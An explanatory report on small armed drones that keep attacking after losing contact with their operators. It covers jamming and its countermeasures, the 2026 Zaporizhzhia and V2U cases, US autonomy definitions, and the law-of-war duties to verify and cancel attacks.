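# Small autonomous weapons out of contact: lost communications and the security of captured systems

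## What is a small autonomous weapon, and why does it lose contact?

Small autonomous weapons are armed drones and similar uncrewed vehicles whose own software can carry out part or all of an attack. Most fly, but some are ground vehicles or boats. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a light aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot steers using video from its nose camera. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it strikes. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired between them. Tanks and artillery dominated the war in Ukraine at first, but it has increasingly become a drone war. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties there.

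The American Reaper, one of the large remotely piloted aircraft that became familiar in the 2000s, costs tens of millions of dollars. A crew flies it over a satellite connection, and its owners expect it back. An FPV drone, by contrast, costs several hundred dollars and has room and battery power for a small computer at most. One of the better-equipped examples is a Russian drone that processes video on board with a Jetson, a compact Nvidia computer, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). An FPV attack drone usually flies only once, because it destroys itself if the attack works and otherwise comes down near the enemy, sometimes in one piece.

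### What passes over the link, and what cuts it

The link is the radio, satellite or cable connection between a weapon and the people who command it. It carries commands to steer the weapon, choose its target, permit a strike or break off. It also carries back video and telemetry (readings such as position, height and battery charge). Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a two-way datalink, through which the operator authorises the strike, watches it and can call it off if conditions on the ground change.

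Either direction of the link can fail on its own. An operator who loses only the video can still steer the weapon but cannot see where it is going. If only the command channel fails, the operator can watch the attack but cannot change or stop it.

Jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, is the cause that gets the most attention. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a signal from a transmitter ten times as far away arrives at a hundredth of the strength. A drone closing on its target is usually moving away from its operator and towards the defender's equipment, so the operator's signal weakens as the jamming gets stronger. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators frequently lose the signal shortly before impact, according to the Spanish HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con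 drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Operators can also lose the signal much earlier. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to hold a connection from launch onwards.

Terrain and range can cut a link without enemy action. Radio signals at the frequencies used for live video travel in roughly straight lines, so hills, buildings or the curve of the earth will block them. A drone that has a clear line to its operator's antenna at an altitude of 100 metres may lose it while descending to attack.

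A satellite connection can get around a hill, but it can fail in other ways. HuffPost reports that the Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a terminal for Starlink, the commercial satellite network, and that a steep dive or abrupt manoeuvre can turn the antenna away from the satellites. A fault can also take the service down, and the company that runs it can restrict it in an area or withdraw it from a customer.

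Crews sometimes choose to be out of contact with a weapon. Anyone with direction-finding equipment can locate a radio transmitter, and on a battlefield the people beside it become a target. Crews may therefore stop transmitting for part of a flight, or send out a weapon with no radio link at all.

Satellite navigation (GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts) is separate from the link to the operator. It gives the drone its position but carries no commands. News reports often conflate the two under "jamming", though *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, distinguishes them. If a drone loses GPS but keeps its link, the pilot can steer by the camera. If it loses the link but keeps GPS, it can still follow a programmed route or fly home. If it loses both, it has only its own sensors. Spoofing, which replaces the true signal with a false one,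 is worse than plain jamming for an unattended drone, because the receiver keeps reporting a position that is wrong and there is no operator watching the video who might notice.

### Four responses to jamming

The simplest response is a cable. A fibre-optic drone unreels a hair-thin glass fibre that carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. The Institute for the Study of War notes that wire-guided munitions are decades old, but Russian forces began to cause serious trouble with fibre-optic drones from mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still racing to match their production. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. That figure covers only the National Guard, not the whole army, but it suggests that jamming does not lead straight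 to autonomy, because a fibre keeps the human pilot in control until impact. However, the spool adds weight, the fibre limits the drone's range, and it can snag or snap, which cuts the link.

Relays keep the radio link but shorten the distance each signal has to travel. A second drone, flying higher or further forward, receives the operator's signal and retransmits it. This restores line of sight when a ridge is in the way and gives the attacking drone a stronger signal. A chain of relays, or a mesh in which every drone passes traffic for the others, extends the range further. But an enemy who jams or shoots down a relay may cut off every drone that depends on it.

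Last-mile autonomy lets software steer the drone through the final seconds of flight, when the link is expected to fail. The operator marks the target on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, whether or not the operator is still connected. Early versions worked poorly. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering into a pile of debris, and in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer was still calling the technology "raw", with cameras on FPV drones unable to recognise a target 500 metres away (both cases come from the Institute for the Study of War). The technology has since spread. Zhluktenko said in 2026 that many Ukrainian drones carry a target-lock function, and the Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) likewise describes drones that pilots still fly by hand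 while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. The link must still last long enough for a person to choose the target, which it may not do against jammers at the front line.

The fourth response is to do without the link for most or all of the flight. The drone navigates by inertial sensors, which estimate its movement from its accelerations and turns, or by comparing camera images with stored maps, as some Ukrainian systems already do, according to Zhluktenko. It then either strikes a location chosen before launch or searches for a target itself. In May 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced a "mother drone" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War judged its actual degree of autonomy unclear. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone flying 200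 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

How much autonomy jamming forces on armies is debatable. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones. The spread of fibre-optic drones suggests that the need is clearest where a cable cannot reach.

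### When is a drone an autonomous weapon?

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may track the target, decide when to fire and home in without help and still count as semi-autonomous.

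The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete set of targets in one place, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify.

A quadcopter with a camera and a small computer can be a semi-autonomous weapon, an autonomous weapon or neither, depending on the software it is running and the order it was given. If its operator marks a truck on the screen and the software follows that truck through jamming, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends it to a stretch of road to attack any tank of a given model that it detects there within twenty minutes, it is an autonomous weapon, because the software picks out the individual tank. If a pilot flies it by hand all the way, it is neither. The airframe, the warhead and possibly the computer are identical in all three cases.

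The ability to loiter does not by itself make a weapon autonomous either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, which predates the 2023 text, does not count a loitering munition as autonomous if it waits and then strikes a target designated by a person. Writers most often cite the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition for attacking air defences, as an example of an autonomous weapon, though Bode and Watts note that no outside observer has established whether any force has fielded it in an autonomous mode. A weapon also does not need modern AI to qualify. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 systems they studied, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

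The US definitions also include the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, which selects its own targets but lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator supervises the weapon over the communications link, so when the link is lost, the operator can no longer intervene, even though the weapon is still classified as operator-supervised. If a semi-autonomous drone loses its link after locking onto a target, a human has already chosen that target but can no longer change the decision.

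People in the field do not use the term "autonomous weapon" consistently. An expert in the UNN report says it is too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, but describes a drone that searches for and identifies a target on its own after an operator guides it to an area. Under the US definition, such a drone is autonomous if it also attacks the target without asking the operator. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the usual definition is so broad that it covers mundane systems in service for decades. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* finds the American categories imprecise because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on their operating mode. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues against looking only at the drone, because the software that combines sensor feeds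 and picks targets may run elsewhere and deserves to count as a weapon system itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to starting over. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update on 5 June, with a deadline of 90 days. The definitions given here are from the 2023 text.

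### Models, keys and the contents of memory

The software that recognises a tank is a model, a mathematical function that takes in an image and outputs an answer. Its weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine the answer. During training, a program runs the model on a large set of labelled pictures and gradually adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted by UNN, describes the result as a system that compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier and adjusts the engine or control surfaces accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator does. This is a fair simplification, although a trained model normally stores only its weights, not the pictures used to train it.

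A classifier is a model that sorts what it sees into categories, such as tank, lorry or bus. It gives each answer a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the designers set a threshold below which the system should not act. If the threshold is 0.80 and an object scores 0.83 as a tank, the software treats it as a tank. That score does not necessarily mean that the classifier is right 83 times in 100, especially when the scene looks unlike the training pictures because of snow, smoke, a burnt-out hull or a decoy. A person can review doubtful cases over a working link, but if the link is lost, the software applies the threshold chosen before launch to all of them.

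Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Encrypting the link stops an enemy from watching the video, and related techniques, which also rely on keys, let the drone reject forged commands. Neither prevents jamming, because noise drowns out a coded signal as well as a plain one. Encryption at rest stops someone who has the drone from reading the data stored on it without the key. But the drone has to read that data itself in flight, which makes it hard to decide where to keep the key.

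What is in the memory varies a great deal. A basic FPV drone may hold little beyond its flight settings and the pairing data for its radio. A more capable one typically carries:

- the autopilot and guidance software;
- the planned route, which may include the launch point and any point of return;
- maps or terrain images for flying without GPS, as Russian experts claim for the Tyuvik attack drone;
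- the model weights, and sometimes pictures or descriptions of particular targets;
- the authorisation limits, meaning the target type, area, time and conditions within which a commander has permitted an attack;
- the keys and settings for its communications;
- logs and recorded video from the flight.

This can add up. The Russian drone with the Jetson computer reportedly has a drive of more than 100 gigabytes.

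Different specialists usually work on making a weapon behave correctly and on protecting its stored data, but both can fall back on remote orders while the link works. The operator can call off a bad attack, or tell a drone that is about to be captured to wipe its memory. Once the link is lost, the operator can do neither.

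## What has happened when drones attacked without a link?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported on 24 August that nobody had been flying it and that its own software had chosen what to attack. Most public knowledge about drones that attack without a link comes from combat footage, intelligence summaries and the companies that make them, but after this strike specialists could examine the wreckage and read the drone's computer. The findings still come from one side in the war: Ukrainian officers, officials and forensic investigators, and drone experts who worked on the same material.

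### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing type that Russian volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood. It reportedly cost around $300 at first, and the twin-engined Molniya-2 has a range of up to 80 kilometres, according to Bondar's (2026) CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

Operators launched the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The drones had no radio link to the operators, and none was transmitting. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news site's summary of the investigation, describes how Ukrainian specialists believe the flight worked. An operator programs a course to a chosen place, and the drone can use stored images of the terrain to stay on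 it. As it approaches, it searches for a type of object its software is trained to recognise and steers towards one. At this station the object was most likely a propane tank.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes how the drone dropped sharply towards the station. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a nearby building. It exploded against the wall, near people sheltering there, without reaching the tanks. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries.

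Ukrainian officials say that Russia had been testing autonomous drones around the city since May. Before 6 July they had found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. On 7 July, before the New York Times report, the Ukrainian interceptor drone maker General Cherry announced that crews using its products had shot down the first Molniyas with "elements of artificial intelligence" near Zaporizhzhia in late June. Interfax-Ukraine's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія" з ШІ* carried the statement and adds that Russian forces were launching up to ten of them at various times of day. Soldiers said the drones were hard to detect because they flew autonomously. General Cherry sells interceptors and so benefits from describing the target as difficult, but its account matches what the investigators later said about drones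 that flew in radio silence.

### What investigators found and what they concluded

Some of the AI-equipped drones launched at the city failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed two of them to the New York Times, whose reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its product, Rzeczpospolita reports. The company says it designs the module for civilian robotics and does not sell it in Russia, though resellers do. Prices for the module start at $249.

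Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so specialists could read what was stored on it. They found terrain images for navigation and code that, by the officials' account, showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack. If the module had been encrypted, investigators would have had only the drone and the damage it caused, and much less basis for discussing target selection. Hindustan Times points out that a treaty allowing one kind of autonomy and banning another would depend on this sort of evidence.

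The reports do not fully establish which drone the readable module came from. Meduza attributes it to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia" but also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The two drones the reporters saw came from earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* refers to debris from the fatal strike and from others in the region, without distinguishing between them. Molniyas that look the same can run different software, so a module from one is only indirect evidence about another, even if both flew in the same series of attacks.

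The remaining claims are inferences, some stronger than others. It seems safe to infer that nobody was steering the drone by radio, because it had no antennas and made no transmissions. A fibre-optic drone would also lack an antenna and make no transmissions, but it would leave a spool and a trail of glass fibre, and none of the accounts mentions either. A pilot steering by cable would also have little use for stored terrain images.

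It is harder to tell whether the software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita objects that a drone without an antenna might just be following a programmed route. Old cruise missiles do the same, and they are not considered to select targets. The evidence against this explanation is the drone's code, which the specialists read as a list of things to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the system a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

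But code on a computer is evidence of what a drone could do, and doesn't establish what this one did in its last few seconds. The software may have recognised a propane tank and steered towards it with a building in the way, mistaken something on the building for a tank, or recognised nothing and continued towards a stored position. Any of these could have ended at the same wall. A flight log, or recorded video with the software's detections marked on it, could show which happened. None of the accounts mentions either for the fatal flight, so the claim about propane tanks is rightly qualified with "most likely".

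Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita reports her statement as conditional on the findings about 6 July holding up. The text of Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls these the first such deaths that "experts believe" Russia has caused, but the headline has no such hedge. International Business Times goes furthest, saying that forensic work "confirmed" what commanders had first suspected from the missing antennas. On the published evidence, the drone very likely had no contact with an operator, and its software was probably choosing the object to hit.

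### The V2U

Claims that Russia's V2U drone picks its own targets go back at least to the spring of 2025. The V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. Bondar concludes that it is "likely" a fully autonomous weapon that Russia has used in combat.

Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2U drones found a computer capable of running software that recognises objects and makes decisions, but did not find the communication components an operator would need to control the drone. V2Us have reportedly kept flying through heavy jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Russian engineers also built a reconnaissance version, with extra batteries in place of the warhead and a parachute for landing.

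On 18 May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist saw six Russian drones, which seem to have been V2Us, flying together. Their wings were different colours, which apparently helped them recognise one another. The Institute for the Study of War, which relayed his account, did not name the model, but the warhead, the Jetson computer and the version with a petrol engine all match. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six, and they needed no operator to approve the final strike.

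Ukrainian military intelligence listed an Intel wireless adapter among the V2U's parts, according to International Business Times, which complicates the description "no communication components". Adapters of this kind usually work over short distances, so engineers might use one to load data before launch, or possibly to pass data between drones flying close together. It is unlikely to connect a drone to an operator 40 kilometres away. An examiner therefore has to judge what each part was for.

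Reports of how drones behaved are weaker evidence than the hardware. Someone watching from the ground or on video can see a drone circle and dive, but not who or what made the choice. For example, ZALA Aero, the maker of the Lancet, an older Russian loitering munition, credits it with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, which could suggest that software guided the last part of the attack. But Ukrainian technical specialists who looked at the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Since even one dive on video is hard for specialists to interpret, seeing a group of drones from the ground is weak evidence that they selected targets independently.

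Bondar cross-checked her material against Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign military experts. She used no classified sources and reports no independent inspection of the drone, so her conclusion relies on the Ukrainian examinations. The published descriptions contain no evidence as direct as the target code from Zaporizhzhia, though Ukrainian analysts have recovered some V2U software and found signs in it of a planned courier version.

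Her April report also says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". This seems slightly inconsistent with her later description of the July deaths as the first documented ones, but both could be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented how the drones found their targets.

### When a person chooses the target first

In most attacks that continue without a link, an operator has already picked the target. Both armies now routinely use this last-mile autonomy, and Bondar reports that every Molniya variant in mass production has a basic form of it. The software uses contrast and movement to follow the object the operator marked, but does not identify whether that object is a tank or a tractor.

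A person has looked at the target of an ordinary Molniya, but nobody had looked at the target in the version that investigators describe at Zaporizhzhia. The remaining danger with the ordinary Molniya is that its lock slips off the target when nobody can correct it, as happened with the Lancet that hit a pile of debris.

Last-mile autonomy is also far more common. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. It is unknown how often the software finished an attack after the link was lost, because an operator may keep control all the way. In an interview, a Lancet operator said he can switch on a feature called "Ira" near the end of an attack, and that it "takes over and does the job".

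Ukraine published unusually specific drone test conditions in September 2026. Seven companies entered drones larger than 10 inches (it is unclear from the announcement whether this measures the frame or the propeller) with a payload of at least 2 kilograms. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on to it from at least 500 metres away, and then hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team needed two hits in at most three attempts. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for procurement, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Brave1 is the government's defence technology programme.

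This is an advance on the "raw" technology of May 2025, which failed at that same distance and had trouble following anything that moved. But the test is only a coarse measure of reliability. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing, which takes at least two hits in three, is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time therefore passes half the time. Seven such drones would produce six or more passes only about 6% of the time, so the entrants were probably better than that. With a hit rate of 70%, six or more would pass slightly more often than not, so the result is compatible with drones that miss three times in ten on a test range. The ministry did not report whether there was jamming, smoke or a second vehicle that the drone could have confused with the first.

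The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the beginning of the year. It gives neither the starting number nor the number of failures, so the hit rate cannot be calculated. If crews flew ten times as many guided drones and hit equally often, the count would rise tenfold without any improvement in the guidance. The claim is good evidence that the technology has spread, which fits the ministry's statement that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets.

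The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that adds a camera and target lock to another maker's drone. According to company figures reported by Hindustan Times, the module costs from $150, adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times. Those prices imply a drone of roughly $750 to $1,500, so the module would add a larger share to the price of the cheapest FPV drones. A fivefold improvement is possible only for crews who previously hit with one drone in five or fewer. But even if the hit rate only doubled and the price rose by 20%, the module would be worth buying, because each hit would cost 40% less.

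There appears to be no independent public comparison of hit rates with and without such guidance. Armies have the data but have reasons to keep it secret. A fair comparison would have to count every launch, including drones that crashed or lost their link before locking on to a target. It would also have to match targets, jamming and pilot skill. Otherwise, the guidance would look worse than it is if crews saved guided drones for the most heavily jammed sectors, and better if they gave them to the best pilots.

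### How autonomous are the drones in service?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had used AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It argued that drones with machine vision could follow a target but could not tell targets apart on their own and still depended on a person's judgement. The claim about scale is now out of date for last-mile autonomy, since target lock is in mass production and a ministry can run seven competing versions against each other.

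The sceptics' case is stronger for drones that choose their own targets, partly because of the launch numbers. A rate of 30 to 50 launches a day is 900 to 1,500 a month. If Russia had kept that up from May 2025, and all those drones had picked their own targets, there should be far more than one well-documented case by August 2026. Perhaps the rate was a short peak, most of the drones hit nothing, nobody recovered the computers, or many of the drones were doing something simpler than the reports suggest. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does not support the idea that autonomous target selection is already routine.

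Russian industry has also promised more than it delivered. In 2021 Kronshtadt, which makes large drones, began promoting an aircraft that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, which would divide tasks among themselves. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded it, and Ukrainian soldiers interviewed by CSIS had not seen it. She considers the lack of evidence significant because Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat.

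Some of Bondar's statements seem to conflict. She wrote in her report that Russia is likely fielding a fully autonomous drone, and she called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of its kind. But according to Defense Daily, she told a webinar on uncrewed systems that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

The best way to reconcile these is to separate what a drone is allowed to decide from how much it can do, and how well. She calls what Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge". At Zaporizhzhia, people chose the area, the launch time and the kinds of object the software would look for. That left the drone one narrow decision, which a cheap computer could make. To take over the rest of an operator's work, a drone would have to search unfamiliar ground, notice that the situation had changed and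 give up an attack that no longer made sense. Nothing in the combat record comes close to that. The US definition of an autonomous weapon sets no minimum standard of competence, so a drone that selects and engages a target without a human counts as one even if it misses.

Officials add to the confusion by also using the word "autonomous" for other things. When he was Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov announced an "autonomous" interceptor that automates 95% of the process of destroying an attack drone. In Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*, he explains that an operator selects the target and orders the strike before the software takes over. Under the American definitions, that makes it a semi-autonomous weapon. Fedorov has separately said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that do select targets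 independently. Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks had been reported as of August 2026.

Even the Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify than the headlines imply, because the accounts differ. According to Hindustan Times, operators sent it to an area without designating a target. According to Meduza, the operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks the exact object to hit there. If Meduza's account is right, a lawyer for the side that launched it could argue that the tanks at one station are a "specific target group" selected by a person, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive. That argument would work only if something confined the software to the tanks at that station. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank that came into view, then the operator chose a class of objects and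 a rough location, and the software chose the target. The authorisation limits loaded on the module, if it had any, would show which was the case, but the published accounts do not describe them.

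## What does the law of war require of an attack that cannot be called off?

Authorisation limits also matter in law, because they are all that remains of the commander's decision once nobody can reach the drone. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has general rules on attacks that still apply to drones without a link, and no special rules for such drones. States wrote most of the general rules down in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but according to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), it accepts the protocol's standard for precautions in attack as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

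### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means that armed forces must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may attack only the latter. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature, but a school or a lorry may contribute only while soldiers are using it, so its status can change while a drone is on its way. If in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians.

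The protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective. Using a drone in a town could fall under that ban if its classifier often mistook buses for troop carriers, even if the crew intended to hit soldiers.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close to it. The protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No formula defines "excessive". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), suggests the vagueness may be deliberate, because it lets commanders use their experience and defend the decision afterwards. But software that has to learn the rule needs precisely labelled examples, which are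 almost impossible to produce for a rule this vague.

An attacker must take precautions even when an attack passes both tests. Article 57 of the protocol requires the attacker to try to find out what is at the target and limit the harm to civilians.

### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006) points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that operations are broader than attacks and include troop movements before any fighting. The duty therefore covers a drone's flight towards its search area, even if the attack has not yet begun. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, whom Jensen quotes, apply the duty to lost links, saying that a failed connection to its operator should not cause an autonomous aircraft to crash into civilian property.

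The next duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and not launch an attack that would be disproportionate. Quéguiner treats verification as a duty to make a proper effort, not to guarantee the right result, but he considers bombing on mere suspicion a violation. If time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker has to update the information. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, similarly says that attackers must revise earlier estimates of civilian harm to account for changes on the ground.

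Attackers must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A drone that strikes the first tank it recognises does not compare targets. Jensen accepts that this choice takes judgement, and that an autonomous weapon would have to be able to choose correctly.

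A lost link most affects the duty in paragraph 2(b). An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

### To whom must it become apparent?

The protocol states this duty in the passive voice, without naming who must carry it out. The United Kingdom addressed this gap when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to people who have both the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

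This works well for some failures. Suppose an operator loses only the command channel and then sees a school bus stop beside the target. The problem is apparent, but the operator cannot stop the attack and so is not at fault for failing to. If the operator has lost only the video, someone watching from another drone might report the bus, and the operator must then call off the attack.

Under the British reading, the duty would never apply to a drone launched with no link, because nobody has the practical possibility of stopping it. This is a strange result, since an army could avoid the duty by removing the radio.

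Jensen avoids this by arguing that every autonomous weapon must itself be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence it receives from outside or gathers on its own. Without a communications link, it can use only the evidence it gathers. He sees nothing inherent in autonomous weapons that would prevent them from meeting this requirement, and he expects states to test for it before use.

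How much this protects civilians depends on what the software checks. A drone can break off when the object stops matching its target type or when it leaves the permitted area. It will not react to a bus next to a targeted tank unless its designers made it look for buses or other signs of civilians. It would also need a rule for how many people at risk make the expected harm excessive. Facts become "apparent" to software only in the sense that a number crosses a threshold someone chose earlier. Software has no legal duties, so responsibility rests with the people who chose the threshold and decided to rely on it.

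Another possible test is what a reasonable operator would have noticed if one had been watching. The protocol uses a similar test to protect people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, prohibiting attacks on anyone who "should be recognized" as such. The duty to cancel has no "should", so a lawyer could argue that it applies only when somebody actually knows of a reason to cancel. But under that reading an attacker would benefit from not looking, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care.

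The most convincing answer is that crews must take precautions earlier, while they can still act on them. If they know the signal usually drops ten seconds before impact, they must settle their doubts before those ten seconds begin. If they will have no contact after launch, they must anticipate beforehand what could make the attack unlawful, and either exclude it through the authorisation limits or not send the drone.

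### What is feasible if the link was left out by choice?

The law requires only precautions that are "feasible". Amended Protocol II to the CCW, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Many states give the word the same meaning in Article 57.

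Lawyers disagree somewhat about how lost capabilities affect this standard. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that armed forces now rely heavily on technology to assess proportionality and take precautions, and that their core obligations do not diminish when that technology fails. The Lieber Institute holds that the law requires less of an attacker who could reasonably know less, and more as better information becomes available. These views are compatible if the duty stays the same while the steps it requires vary. A crew under heavy jamming must still do everything feasible, though less may be feasible.

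An army that chooses to do without a communications link is partly responsible for its own lack of information. Article 57 also applies to the choice of weapon, so a commander cannot pick a drone that nobody can stop and then treat the inability to stop it as beyond their control. The commander has to compare it with the alternatives. If a fibre-optic drone could reach the same target and would let a pilot abort the attack, sending a drone without a link into a populated area is hard to defend. But if the target is in open country beyond the reach of any cable, and jamming would cut a radio link long before the drone arrived, removing the radio would add little risk to civilians.

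The need to hide the crew from enemy direction finders also counts, but it is one military consideration among several, and it justifies more risk on an empty road than beside a block of flats. Cost is harder to assess. Quéguiner says that the law does not require states to own sophisticated means of reconnaissance, but does require them to use the most effective means reasonably available. An army with linked drones in the same depot would struggle to argue that they are unavailable because unlinked ones are slightly cheaper.

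### Shells, missiles and drones that search

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, trace the problem of weapons that cannot be called back to the first person who threw a rock in anger. Nobody thinks artillery is unlawful because a gunner cannot recall a shell. Jensen says an attacker using such weapons must keep checking the attack and be ready to cancel it until launch.

A howitzer shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away takes roughly a minute to land. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres in that time, so only people already near the target can walk into the blast. The area from which someone could reach the target is π(*vt*)², where *v* is walking speed and *t* is the time since the last check. That is about two hectares after a minute and 225 times as much, nearly five square kilometres, after a quarter of an hour. This estimate ignores roads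 and walls, and most people in the area will not walk towards the target, but it shows how quickly a check goes out of date.

Bode and Watts found that current loitering munitions designed to attack people can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. They stress that the precise target is unclear at launch and during flight. Of the 24 systems they examined, 14 can attack people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas.

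A long flight is not decisive by itself. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles could fly for well over an hour and could not be called off (later versions have a satellite link), but planners sent them against fixed places and could study a building and its neighbours for days beforehand. A fire-and-forget anti-tank missile also steers itself, but the gunner has chosen a particular vehicle and the missile usually arrives within seconds. Ordinary last-mile autonomy is similar, as long as the lock holds. The Harpy can stay up for as long as nine hours, according to a source Jensen cites, and nobody picks its particular target. However, it looks for enemy radars, which are almost always military.

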